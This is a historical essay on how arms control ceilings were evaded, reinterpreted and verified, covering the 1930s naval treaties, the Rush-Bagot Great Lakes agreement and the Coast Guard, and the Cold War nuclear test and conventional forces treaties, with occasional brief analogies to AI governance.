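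A second conference, in London in 1930, added the missing tonnage totals for the three largest navies. It classed cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light. The table gives the tonnage limits from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
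| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

France and Italy didn't accept these totals, so the other three wanted protection in case outsiders began a building race. Under Article 21, if one of the three thought an outsider's new ships threatened its security, it could raise its own totals after explaining why. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

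### Carriers too small to count

The Washington Treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built exclusively to carry aircraft. A smaller ship with a flight deck was therefore not legally a carrier, and its weight didn't count towards the carrier total. The United States could have built seven small carriers of 9,900 tons each without using any of its carrier allowance. Together they would have added 69,300 tons, about as much as it had left in that allowance.

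The London Treaty closed this gap by defining a carrier as a ship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". It also barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from having guns above 6.1 inches. Because of the word "exclusively", a navy could still put a flight deck on a cruiser and count it as a cruiser, but the treaty allowed such decks on no more than a quarter of a country's cruiser tonnage. A 1936 treaty changed the test to whether a ship was designed or adapted "primarily" for aircraft, which made it harder to avoid the carrier category by giving a ship a second purpose.

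### Exempt ships and training ships

The London negotiators didn't want to count every patrol boat. They exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons completely, and also exempted those between 600 and 2,000 tons that met all of these conditions:

- no gun above 6.1 inches
- no more than four guns above 3 inches
- no equipment for launching torpedoes
- a designed speed of no more than 20 knots

A country could build as many exempt ships as it liked. The exemption was hard to abuse because it depended on what a ship could do. A fast ship with torpedo tubes would count towards the destroyer total even if its navy called it a patrol vessel. Supply ships and troop transports had to meet further conditions, such as carrying no armour or minelaying equipment.

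The treaty let the United States, Britain and Japan each convert one battleship that they would otherwise have had to scrap into a training ship, but they had to weaken it first. They had to remove the conning tower, much of the side armour, all but three of the gun turrets, and any boilers not needed to reach 18 knots. A government could have put these parts back, but the work would have taken months in a shipyard, where other countries might have noticed it. Changing the permitted purpose of an AI model, by contrast, may require only a new contract.

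### The guns of the *Mogami* class

The line between heavy and light cruisers was easier to get around. In 1931 Japan began work on the *Mogami*, the first of four cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. These guns were just small enough for the ships to count as light cruisers, which mattered because Japan could have only 12 heavy ones. But the designers planned the ships so that the navy could later replace the guns with 8-inch ones. From 1939 the navy gave each ship ten 8-inch guns and reclassified all four as heavy cruisers.

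The London Treaty had expired by the time the guns were replaced, so the change didn't break it. The treaty's weakness was that it classified a ship by the guns on board, which a navy could change much faster than it could build a new hull. A stricter rule might have classified a cruiser by the largest guns its structure could take, but other governments would then have needed to examine its plans or the ship itself.

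The 1936 treaty added a requirement that members give four months' notice before altering a ship in a way that would change its category. This might have helped, but Japan no longer belonged to any of these treaties by the time it fitted the new guns.

### What the ceilings prevented

The Washington Treaty's lists required the United States, Britain and Japan to give up 76 capital ships, of which 45 were finished and 31 were under construction or only planned. Navies converted a few of these into carriers and could keep several others disarmed. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides from a naval wargaming group, puts the tonnage given up by all five treaty countries at more than 1.6 million. This rough figure is plausible, since it implies about 21,000 tons per ship if those three countries account for nearly all of it. The five countries kept about 1.8 million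 tons of capital ships.

The London Treaty removed another nine capital ships from the battle fleets, including the three that could become training ships. It also extended the pause in building new ones to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still build ships they had been entitled to start earlier. The three largest navies started no new battleships during the more than 13 years the Washington Treaty was in force, except for the two that Britain had permission to build.

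Compliance with the limits on individual ships was worse. Naval Gazing refers to extensive cheating and calls the *Mogami* class probably the worst case. Japan declared that these cruisers displaced 8,500 tons each. When the Royal Navy's head of ship design heard this figure in 1935, he concluded that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying".

The ships' real design weight was 9,500 tons, and on trials they weighed 11,169. The trial figure probably includes some fuel, but one estimate puts their standard displacement at about 11,000 tons. That was 29 per cent more than Japan had declared and 10 per cent above the limit for any cruiser. Because the designers had tried to save weight, the ships were unstable and firing the guns cracked welds in the hull, so Japan had to add bulges to the sides.

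Japan's earlier *Myōkō* class weighed 11,633 tons, 16 per cent over the limit. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were 9 per cent over the 33,000-ton limit for carriers, unless one accepts the American reading of the 3,000-ton clause. Some ships were below their limits. The *Pensacola* class, the first American cruisers built under the treaty, weighed 9,100 tons.

The four *Mogami*-class ships, the four *Myōkō*-class ships and the two American carriers exceeded their limits or declared weights by about 22,500 tons in all, or 1.4 per cent of the 1.6 million tons that the Washington Treaty removed. Other ships were overweight too, but the total excess would have had to be many times larger to cancel the reduction. But a cruiser with an extra 1,600 tons for armour and guns has a real advantage over one within the limit. The cheating therefore weakened the balance between individual ships more than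 it weakened the ceiling on whole fleets.

### Notice, expiry and escalation

The Washington Treaty was to end for all its members two years after any one of them gave notice, but no earlier than 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934, so the treaty ended on that date. The London limits expired the same day.

Britain and Japan had discussed how many ships each might build under a new agreement. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, the figures included six new capital ships and 17,500 tons of submarines for Britain, and two new capital ships and 60,000 tons of submarines for Japan. By Japan's definitions, this would have given Britain the advantage in "offensive" warships and Japan the advantage in "defensive" ones. The Japanese negotiators refused to take responsibility for the proposal. According to Military Wiki, when the naval powers met again in December 1935, Japan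 asked for a fleet equal to those of Britain and the United States and withdrew after those two countries refused.

Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. Italy, which was under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, declined to sign. The new treaty did not limit total tonnage, because the signatories wouldn't restrict the size of their fleets while Japan remained free to build. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for each battleship and lowered the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14.

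Both limits could rise if other countries didn't observe them. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any member of the Washington Treaty hadn't agreed to 14 inches by April 1937 at the latest. Japan didn't agree, so the higher limit applied. The United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns, but Britain kept 14-inch guns on its *King George V* class because it couldn't accept a delay in construction.

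The procedure for raising the weight limit was slower. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship above the limits, a member could announce that it also needed to exceed them. The members then had three months to negotiate the smallest possible increase, after which each could act independently. Navy General Board notes that, contrary to a common belief, the treaty did not raise the weight limit automatically.

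On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States used this procedure to raise the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower limit, but that 45,000 tons was the lowest the three could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain promised not to build above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar agreement that day. Italy joined in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

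The escalation clause gave members an alternative to leaving the treaty, and they kept a common limit for a little longer. But it also let countries outside the treaty put pressure on that limit, and any new limit had to be high enough for the member that wanted the largest ships. The United States soon ordered battleships of 45,000 tons. The treaty was due to last until the end of 1942, but war broke out in Europe in September 1939.

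### Why the system ended

Explanations of the collapse give different weight to cheating, the politics of the 1930s and the members' changing interests. Cheating seems the least convincing main cause. Japan, which had gained from its own overweight ships, ended the system, while Britain and the United States wanted to keep limits. Japan also gave notice of withdrawal before it finished the first *Mogami*-class cruiser in July 1935, so that class, the worst known breach, can't have caused the split.

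Japan objected to the ratio itself. In 1922 Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led its delegation, had accepted a smaller fleet because the treaty would also reduce the American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The London agreement was already controversial in Japan. It succeeded partly because the Depression left governments short of money, according to Naval Gazing (2019). By 1934 Japan's government no longer accepted Katō's reasoning and wanted equality.

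This history can support the view that the politics of the 1930s destroyed a workable system, or that the treaties succeeded for as long as their members wanted them. The two views differ mainly over whether an agreement has failed when a member lawfully gives notice and leaves. It is harder to tell how much the ceilings achieved beyond what governments would have done anyway. They clearly had an effect in the 1920s, since the United States alone had to abandon 13 unfinished capital ships, though it completed two of them as aircraft carriers. Their effect after 1930 is less certain, because the Depression might have stopped much of the building even without a treaty.

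## The Great Lakes agreement of 1817 and the armed Coast Guard

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lasted less than fifteen years, but an agreement with a much shorter text has limited warships on the Great Lakes since 1817. Britain and the United States made it, and Canada later took over Britain's side. Neither side has ever formally changed the agreement's numerical limits. Yet both have kept vessels on the lakes that seem to exceed those limits, because the two governments have repeatedly changed which vessels count and what those vessels may do.

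### Four small ships each

Both sides built fleets on the lakes during the War of 1812. After the war the United States proposed to limit them, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, accepted in a note of 28 April 1817. Richard Rush, the acting secretary of state, replied the next day. The Government of Canada's *Exchange of Notes Between the United Kingdom and the United States* reproduces both notes, which together make up the Rush-Bagot Agreement. They confine each country's "naval force" to:

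- one vessel on Lake Ontario
- two vessels on the Upper Lakes
- one vessel on Lake Champlain

Each vessel may have a burden, or carrying capacity, of up to 100 tons and one cannon firing an 18-pound ball. Each country may have four ships, for a total of up to 400 tons and four guns. The two governments also agreed to dismantle "all other armed vessels" on the lakes and to build or arm no other "vessels of war" there. They promised to use the permitted ships only in ways that wouldn't interfere with the proper duties of the other side's armed vessels. Either government can end the agreement with six months' notice.

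President James Monroe told Congress that the arrangement prevented "useless expense" and, more importantly, the danger of a collision between armed vessels, according to History News Network's *Nuclear Weapons, The Great Lakes and Lake Champlain*. What the cap was meant to prevent is therefore on record, though not in the notes themselves.

The notes also do not provide for inspection or define their terms, including "naval force", "armed vessels" and "vessels of war". A customs boat with a gun is an armed vessel, but whether it belongs to a naval force could depend on what it can do or on which department runs it.

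### Two navies over the limit

The limits caused little trouble until 1838, when armed bands from the United States began raiding Canada in support of a rebellion there. Henry Fox, the British minister, told the State Department that Britain needed a larger force on the lakes than the agreement allowed. He promised that the force would only guard the Canadian provinces and Britain would withdraw it as early as possible. The US government didn't object at first. But in September 1841 a US marshal reported a 500-ton British steamer near Niagara Falls, ready to carry eighteen guns. Daniel Webster, the secretary of state, then complained that a vague fear of future danger couldn't justify preparing ships beyond the limit.

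By then Congress had provided $100,000 for armed vessels on the lakes, on condition that the agreement with Britain authorised them. The result was the *Michigan*, a steamer built in Pittsburgh and carried in pieces to Lake Erie. It exceeded the agreement's limits on both tonnage and guns. Britain protested in July 1844, and Secretary of State John Calhoun replied by citing reports of two formidable British warships on the lakes. According to *War Vessels on the Lakes* (Marine Review, 1892), nothing came of the correspondence.

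Both navies had now exceeded the limit on ship size, but neither built a large fleet. The historian Callahan wrote in *Agreement of 1817* (1897) that the *Michigan* was the only naval force on the lakes for nearly half a century, apart from a brief period during the American Civil War. The United States thus had one oversized ship but three fewer ships than the agreement allowed.

### Vessels under the Treasury

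The longest dispute was about revenue cutters, the small armed ships that the US Treasury used to enforce customs law. They could also serve in a war. During an undeclared naval war with France in the late 1790s, cutters made up a third of the American fleet and operated under the navy's direction for much of the conflict.

In 1858 Britain complained that the United States was building six armed cutters for the lakes. Washington didn't reply. It considered vessels under Treasury control to be outside the "naval force" the agreement limited. Larkmoor used the same kind of argument when it moved its training run to a non-profit institute.

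The text gave the American position some support, because the negotiators knew that cutters existed and limited naval forces without mentioning them. But the history of the agreement supports the opposite reading. Callahan reports that President James Madison, whose administration made the original proposal, had wanted to reduce cutters to the "minimum of size and force, if allowed at all". *Naval force on the Lakes*, an August 1817 report in the Niagara Spectator, described the permitted ships as "revenue cutters", two on each lake with two guns each. The newspaper got the numbers wrong, so it is a poor guide to the legal meaning, but its wording suggests that people living beside the lakes saw little difference between a cutter and a small warship.

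Some American officials were unsure too. In May 1864 Treasury Secretary Salmon Chase asked Secretary of State William Seward whether the agreement restricted the size and guns of revenue vessels. Seward answered that he wasn't prepared to acknowledge that it did. A few days later he assured Britain that a new cutter was not part of the naval force and would be used only to prevent smuggling.

That assurance became harder to believe within months. In September Confederate agents operating from Canada seized a passenger steamer on Lake Erie, intending to capture the *Michigan* and free prisoners of war. Senator John Sherman responded with a bill for six more revenue cutters to protect lake shipping from another such attack. Defence against a wartime enemy is ordinarily a navy's job, but cutters could do it without counting toward the American allowance.

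By 1892 the cutter *Johnson*, stationed at Milwaukee, measured 449 tons and carried three guns, the largest a 30-pounder. Taken at face value, that exceeds the combined tonnage of all four warships the United States was permitted, though officials may have calculated it differently from the tonnage in the 1817 notes.

Canada was using the same category by then. When it built three vessels at Owen Sound, Ontario, and called them revenue cutters, some American officials suspected they were warships. The Marine Review dismissed the American reports as an attempt to get money from Congress for two new American cutters. Callahan concluded in 1897 that both sides seemed to regard revenue vessels as outside the agreement. Their conduct supports him, but neither government had formally accepted the other's exemption, and this still mattered in 2003.

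### A notice given and withdrawn

The Confederate raids also nearly ended the agreement. On 24 October 1864 Seward instructed the American minister in London to give notice that the United States would be free to increase its naval force after six months. Congress approved the notice in February 1865. By then Canada had passed a law against such raids and the war was nearly over, and on 8 March Seward announced that the United States would keep to the agreement.

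It isn't certain that he withdrew the notice in time. Seward's announcement in March was ambiguous. The Marine Review dates the withdrawal to nearly two months after the six months ended, while Naval Marine Archive's *Rush-Bagot Agreement* dates it to before then. Congress had approved the notice but never voted to take it back. In 1878 the secretary of the navy, Richard Thompson, still thought only Congress could decide whether the limits applied, but the State Department treated them as binding, and Britain agreed. The agreement may therefore have survived a lawful termination simply because both governments behaved as if it hadn't happened.

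### From a ceiling to a duty to inform

The US Navy sometimes read the agreement more strictly than it had to. In 1890 a Michigan shipyard made the lowest bid for the *Bancroft*, a training ship for the Naval Academy in Maryland. The navy refused to consider the bid because the agreement bans building "vessels of war" on the lakes, even for use elsewhere. Callahan thought the navy could have argued that a hull wasn't a warship until it received its armour and guns. He suspected that the navy also disliked having to ask permission to take finished ships to the sea through Canadian waters. The Treasury, meanwhile, was sailing a 449-ton armed cutter on the lakes.

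The two governments adopted something close to Callahan's argument when war threatened in 1939. In a series of diplomatic notes, they kept the original text and agreed on new ways to interpret it.

| Year | What the governments allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 and 1940 | Shipyards on the lakes could install guns on new warships | The guns had to be unusable until the ship left the lakes |
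| 1942 | Shipyards could install the guns fully and test them | Only until the end of the war |
| 1946 | Either country could station naval vessels on the lakes for training | It had to give the other full information in advance |

The 1946 notes made the largest change. Canada proposed that the "spirit of the Agreement rather than its detailed provisions" should guide the two countries, and the United States accepted. Before sending training ships to the lakes, each government must tell the other how many vessels it will send, where they will be, what they will do and what weapons they will carry. The notes set no maximum for any of these, so for training ships they in effect replaced the 1817 limits with a duty to notify.

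Canada followed a similar procedure about sixty years later, when the frigate HMCS *Toronto* toured cities on both sides of the lakes. According to the National Post, the Canadian embassy first had to send the State Department a formal note. The ship's captain joked that he didn't have to account for his cannonballs but did have to say how many anti-ship missiles he had.

### Machine guns in 2003

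After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Coast Guard, the successor to the Treasury's cutter service, wanted to mount machine guns on its vessels on the Great Lakes. It asked the State Department to confirm that the agreement didn't prohibit this. In the *Department of State letter to the U.S. Coast Guard*, James Derham, an acting assistant secretary, accepted most of the legal argument. Earlier American statements supported an exemption for revenue cutters, and he found nothing in the agreement that required Canada's consent.

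Derham still concluded that the United States shouldn't arm the Coast Guard vessels without first notifying and consulting Canada, and he offered to arrange talks quickly. He wrote that it was "not clear" that Canada had ever accepted the exemption. Both countries had tolerated departures from the agreement, but they had documented them in extensive notes and consultations.

Officials from the two countries met in Ottawa on 17 March 2003. The U.S. Government's *Pro memoria note recording consultations between the United States and Canada* (2003) set out the results on 22 April. Both governments agreed that the 1817 agreement "was not intended to cover law enforcement vessels" carrying the kind of light weapons the Coast Guard proposed. The note added that these vessels belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and were not naval forces under the Department of Defense.

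The exemption came with conditions:

- Armed Coast Guard vessels would not enforce the law in Canadian waters.
- Every Coast Guard vessel on the lakes would dismantle and stow these weapons when in Canadian waters or ports.
- Vessels enforcing fishing rules would carry no weapons in Canadian waters, even in storage.

These conditions serve nearly the same purpose as the 1817 promise that neither side's ships would interfere with the other's. They are fairly easy to check, because a Canadian official can see whether a visiting cutter has a machine gun on its deck.

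In American waters the exemption is much looser. It covers M-60 and .50-calibre machine guns "or like automatic weapons", and doesn't limit the number of guns or the number and size of vessels. A Coast Guard ship with missiles would clearly fall outside it, but the two countries would have to argue about anything in between. The old limit would help little, because it is based on the weight of a gun's ball, a very poor measure of a weapon that fires hundreds of small bullets a minute.

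The argument about departments is also weaker than it sounds, because under American law the Coast Guard is one of the armed forces and the president can transfer it to the navy. The same boats with the same guns would then no longer fit the description in the note. Canada accepted the exemption anyway, and reserved the right to arm its own law enforcement vessels similarly.

### Thirty-four firing ranges

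The Coast Guard then needed to train its crews to use the guns. In 2006 it held 24 live-fire exercises on the lakes with little public notice. In August it proposed 34 permanent firing zones, 14 of them on Lake Michigan. The zones would lie at least five miles offshore, according to Marine Link's *Guns on Coast Guard Vessels Trigger Protest* (2006). Crews might have fired as many as 430,000 lead bullets a year, which a single gun firing continuously at 600 rounds a minute would use in about twelve hours.

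Marine Link reported a Coast Guard spokesperson's statement that a 2004 "understanding" with Canada allowed the ranges. The record of the 2003 talks describes patrols and border security but doesn't mention target practice. Crews with a weapon would naturally train with it, but firing zones affect other people on the lakes far more than an unfired gun does.

Boat owners worried about stray bullets, which could travel more than two miles. Environmental groups objected to the lead, and charter captains pointed out that some zones were near good fishing grounds. Mayors in both countries complained that nobody had told them about the earlier exercises. The Los Angeles Times' *Coast Guard agrees to hold its fire on Great Lakes* reported that the Coast Guard's place in the Department of Homeland Security exempted it from holding public hearings or studying the environmental effects. The move to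 that department had thus changed the service's duties at home as well as helping its case under the agreement.

Members of Congress forced the Coast Guard to hold hearings, and most of the more than 1,000 comments it received were negative. In December 2006 it dropped its plan for the ranges and admitted that it hadn't informed the public properly, but it kept the machine guns on its boats. Public pressure seems to have stopped the ranges more than the agreement did, since the decisive objections were about safety, pollution and fishing.

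### Relabelling or consultation

The agreement's numerical limits no longer work as a ceiling. Large cutters were exempted because they belonged to the Treasury, training ships because of their purpose, and Coast Guard boats because they enforce the law. Each exemption was reasonable in its time, but together they cover most of the armed vessels that either country would want on the lakes in peacetime. The agreement is still in force, but it prevents far less than that suggests.

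McManus (2009), in *Stability and Flexibility*, reads the same history more favourably, arguing that the two countries adapted the agreement to new conditions in small steps while preserving its principles, and that the changes after 2001 continued that pattern. The State Department's letter is good evidence for this view. The department's officials believed the law supported their position, but they still made the Coast Guard wait for talks with Canada. A government that wanted to use the law enforcement label only to escape the cap would have had no reason to make it wait.

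McManus's reading is more convincing for the period since 1939 than for the nineteenth century. The United States didn't consult Britain about the six cutters of the 1850s or answer the British complaint. The modern exemptions came through talks or an exchange of notes, usually with conditions. Monroe's purpose of avoiding wasteful fleets and dangerous encounters has survived, along with a habit of giving notice. That habit is not in the 1817 text, which lets a country keep its permitted ships without telling anyone.

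The agreement's own contribution to the peace is harder to judge. The best evidence comes from the years when relations were bad. In 1840 American officers reported that Britain had strengthened several border forts, which the agreement didn't cover, and had about 20,000 regular troops in its Canadian provinces. The build-up on the lakes was much smaller. When Webster complained about British steamers, he could point to an agreed limit, and Britain reduced its force after the scare. The agreement seems to have given both governments a level to return to. But comparing forts with ships doesn't isolate the agreement's effect, because Britain was also using its army to suppress a rebellion inside Canada.

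Both sides also had practical reasons for restraint. American merchants owned thirty or forty steamers on the lakes in 1841, and senators expected to arm them quickly if war came, so a permanent fleet would have added little. Callahan notes that British politicians had long accepted that they couldn't win a shipbuilding race there. Britain therefore had more to lose than the United States from ending the agreement over the oversized *Michigan*.

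Friendly relations explain most of the rest, particularly in the twentieth century. The agreement has no inspectors, no court and no definition of a warship, and a hostile neighbour could have exploited all of these gaps. Canada could accept the Coast Guard's new guns because it didn't expect them to be used against Canadians. Eugene Rostow, President Reagan's arms control director, told the Senate in 1981 that such agreements can prevent friction from turning into war where there is already "a general political understanding about the limits of rivalry". Without that understanding, a change of label looks very different, as it did when the Soviet Union moved army units to its navy at the end of the Cold War.

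## Two Cold War ceilings: nuclear test yields and armies in Europe

The Soviet Union nearly wrecked a new treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe when it moved army units to its navy and claimed that the limits didn't cover equipment under naval command. The treaty contained no such exemption. The two superpowers had avoided a similar quarrel in the 1970s, when they capped the size of nuclear weapon tests and then applied the same cap to peaceful nuclear explosions. But they spent years arguing about how to measure the explosions, and the two treaties that set these caps didn't enter into force until December 1990.

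### One limit for two purposes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 3 July 1974, banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. A kiloton is roughly the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons, so the treaty allowed tests more than eleven times as powerful.

The limit did not apply to peaceful explosions, which engineers in both countries had proposed for jobs such as digging canals and releasing natural gas. A 1976 White House summary, the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, states that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of nuclear weapons and that of peaceful nuclear explosives. Without further rules, either government could have set off a 500-kiloton warhead far from its usual test site and called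 it an excavation project. Article III of the 1974 treaty therefore committed both countries to negotiate a second treaty.

Peaceful explosions needed their own rules because a government can confine weapon tests to a few known sites, but it has to set off explosions for a canal where the canal will run. Treating peaceful explosions separately was diplomatically awkward because India had described its first nuclear test, in May 1974, as one. The State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* noted foreign comment that the 1974 treaty seemed to accept peaceful nuclear explosives as a distinct category.

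The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, set the same limit of 150 kilotons per explosion. It covered every nuclear explosion outside the declared weapon test sites, so the location decided which treaty applied, whatever purpose a government announced. An agreed statement added that testing a new explosive did not count as a peaceful application. According to NTI's *PNE Treaty*, neither country could leave this treaty while the earlier one was in force. The limit also applied to peaceful explosions they carried out in other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET)*.

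### Several explosions at once

A large engineering project might require a row of charges that go off almost together. Ten 100-kiloton charges would each comply with the limit, but distant instruments might record them as one 1,000-kiloton explosion. A government could hide a 300-kiloton weapon test among them.

The 1976 treaty therefore had a special rule for group explosions, which it defined as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart and linked by distances of no more than 40 kilometres. A group could exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other country could identify each explosion and determine its yield. No group could exceed 1,500 kilotons.

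The treaty required more verification as the total yield rose. The State Department explained that a hidden extra device was more likely to escape notice in a group of explosions totalling 500 to 1,500 kilotons, so the treaty provided for a local network of seismometers for groups in that range. Foreign observers could also confirm the geology and check that the work fitted its stated purpose.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* gives a minimum depth for each explosion:

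minimum depth in metres = 30 × (planned yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4)

For 150 kilotons, the minimum depth is about 131 metres. It also helps with measurement, because a very shallow explosion sends less of its energy into the ground and can look smaller than it is.

### From a tremor to a yield

Until 1988 neither government could place instruments beside the other's tests, so each relied mainly on distant seismometers. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, described the method in 1988. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude. For P waves, the fast compression waves that travel deep through the Earth, the formula is:

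magnitude = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the size of the ground movement in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. Seismologists average the readings from many stations and adjust for the geology of the test site. They then convert the result into a yield with a formula based on earlier explosions of known size.

The US government kept its main conversion formulas secret. But the Office of Technology Assessment published one for Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, from explosions in water-saturated rock like that in Nevada. With Y as the yield in kilotons:

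magnitude = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)²

For a yield of 150 kilotons, log Y is 2.176 and the magnitude is almost exactly 6. The table shows the yield the formula gives for the same explosion if the measured magnitude is slightly wrong.

| Error in magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0.2 too low | 83 kilotons |
| 0.1 too low | 111 kilotons |
| None | 150 kilotons |
| 0.1 too high | 204 kilotons |
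| 0.2 too high | 279 kilotons |

An error of 0.2 could make a lawful test look like a flagrant breach, or a 279-kiloton test look lawful. Errors of this size were common at single stations, where P-wave readings typically varied by 0.1 to 0.15 even after corrections. Averaging readings from many stations reduced only the errors that differed from one station to another.

American officials usually described their estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to a factor of two. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, this meant a 95 per cent chance that the true yield was between 75 and 300. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could already reduce the factor to about 1.5 by combining several kinds of seismic wave. Calibrating their formulas with Soviet explosions of known yield could reduce it further to 1.3, which would give a range of about 115 to 195 kilotons for the same estimate.

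### Cold rock and large signals

Averaging more readings could not correct for the difference between the two countries' test sites. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and transmits the waves well, so an explosion there produces a larger signal than an equal one in Nevada (Evernden and Marsh 1987). The difference is about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

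Suppose that each tenfold increase in yield adds 0.8 to the P-wave magnitude, an assumed figure, and that an analyst overlooks a site difference of 0.35:

10^(0.35 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 2.7

The analyst would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 2.7, so a 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 410 kilotons. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the American government to increase the correction, and it did so several times in the decade before 1988.

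A correction that was right on average for Kazakhstan could still be wrong for a particular test. After Soviet scientists published some yields, Ringdal (1989) compared them with seismic records and found a difference of 0.13 between explosions in two parts of the same test area. P-wave magnitudes also varied much more than Lg-wave magnitudes. This comparison used only four explosions, but the result supported using more than one kind of wave.

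### The American accusations

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 1974 treaty. Some had produced much larger P-wave magnitudes than American tests at the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan had also grown about two years after the treaty was signed, which some people took as a sign that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it.

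The evidence for a breach was weak. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. Analysts using the same method got best estimates above 150 kilotons for about as many American tests. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will be higher.

The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues examined the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. Using P waves alone and a site correction of 0.35, they estimated yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Adding surface-wave data where available lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150. Broader statistical studies, including one at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, also found a pattern consistent with compliance.

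The growth of the Soviet tests had other possible explanations. A similar pattern had occurred in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, to Kazakhstan. In 1987 it also offered to let American scientists calibrate the Kazakhstan site. Calibration would improve estimates of past tests as well as future ones, so the offer would have been risky for a government hiding serious breaches. This evidence makes systematic cheating unlikely, though it doesn't prove that every test was within the limit.

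### Errors, cheating and slight breaches

Critics of the treaty tended to treat the range of uncertainty as room for cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed, because a cheating government can't know in advance whether random error will understate or overstate a particular test's yield.

Suppose a country tests repeatedly at 225 kilotons, 50 per cent above the 150-kiloton limit, and outsiders can measure each test to within a factor of two. A single test has about a 21 per cent chance of measuring above 300 kilotons, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for a test at the limit. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one such reading is about 90 per cent at 225 kilotons and about 22 per cent at 150, so one high reading proves little. The pattern across many tests is better evidence, if the correction for geology is right.

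The country carrying out a test can't predict the yield of an experimental device exactly, so it may exceed the limit by accident. The two countries agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them.

This allowance gave designers some room for mistakes without raising the ceiling to, say, 165 kilotons, which governments might have treated as the new target. It did not settle how to handle errors in the other side's measurements. Disputed scores for AI models raise the same two problems, because developers can't fully predict a result and testers can't measure it exactly.

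### The joint experiment of 1988

For years, the difficulty of measuring yields also held up an exchange of data that could have made them easier to measure. The 1974 treaty required each country to share geological data and the yields of two calibration tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Many senators did not want to ratify a treaty whose limit they thought the United States couldn't check. Sceptics also pointed out that the treaty gave neither country a way to confirm the yields the other reported.

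Earlier, the president had also delayed the 1974 treaty, holding it back from the Senate until July 1976 because he was waiting for the treaty on peaceful explosions. That year both governments announced that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit even without ratification.

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let scientists from the other measure one explosion at its test site. The Americans used a system called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole next to the explosive before the test. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. Scientists can calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. For tests above 50 kilotons, CORRTEX was expected to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, about the same as seismology at a calibrated site.

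The experiment gave each side a measurement that relied on neither the other's word nor distant seismometers. The two governments then negotiated detailed new rules for checking tests. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Senate unanimously approved both treaties on 25 September 1990. The treaties entered into force on 11 December, more than 16 years after the first was signed.

The limit had therefore restrained the largest tests for most of its existence without being formally binding. It had a modest effect on nuclear weapons. The number of tests did not fall after 1974, and both countries kept developing new warheads.

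### Limits on armies in Europe

The ceilings on military equipment in Europe were already in trouble when the test treaties were entering into force. On 19 November 1990 the 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. They wanted neither alliance to be able to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. The treaty limited five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and gave governments 40 months after it entered into force to make the cuts.

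The first two columns of figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' reproduction of the treaty. The others show equipment that the Soviet Union had left out of its total and later listed in its *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991).

| | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country | Coastal defence | Naval infantry | Strategic Rocket Forces |
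|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 813 | 120 | 0 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 972 | 753 | 1,701 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 846 | 234 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | – | – | – |
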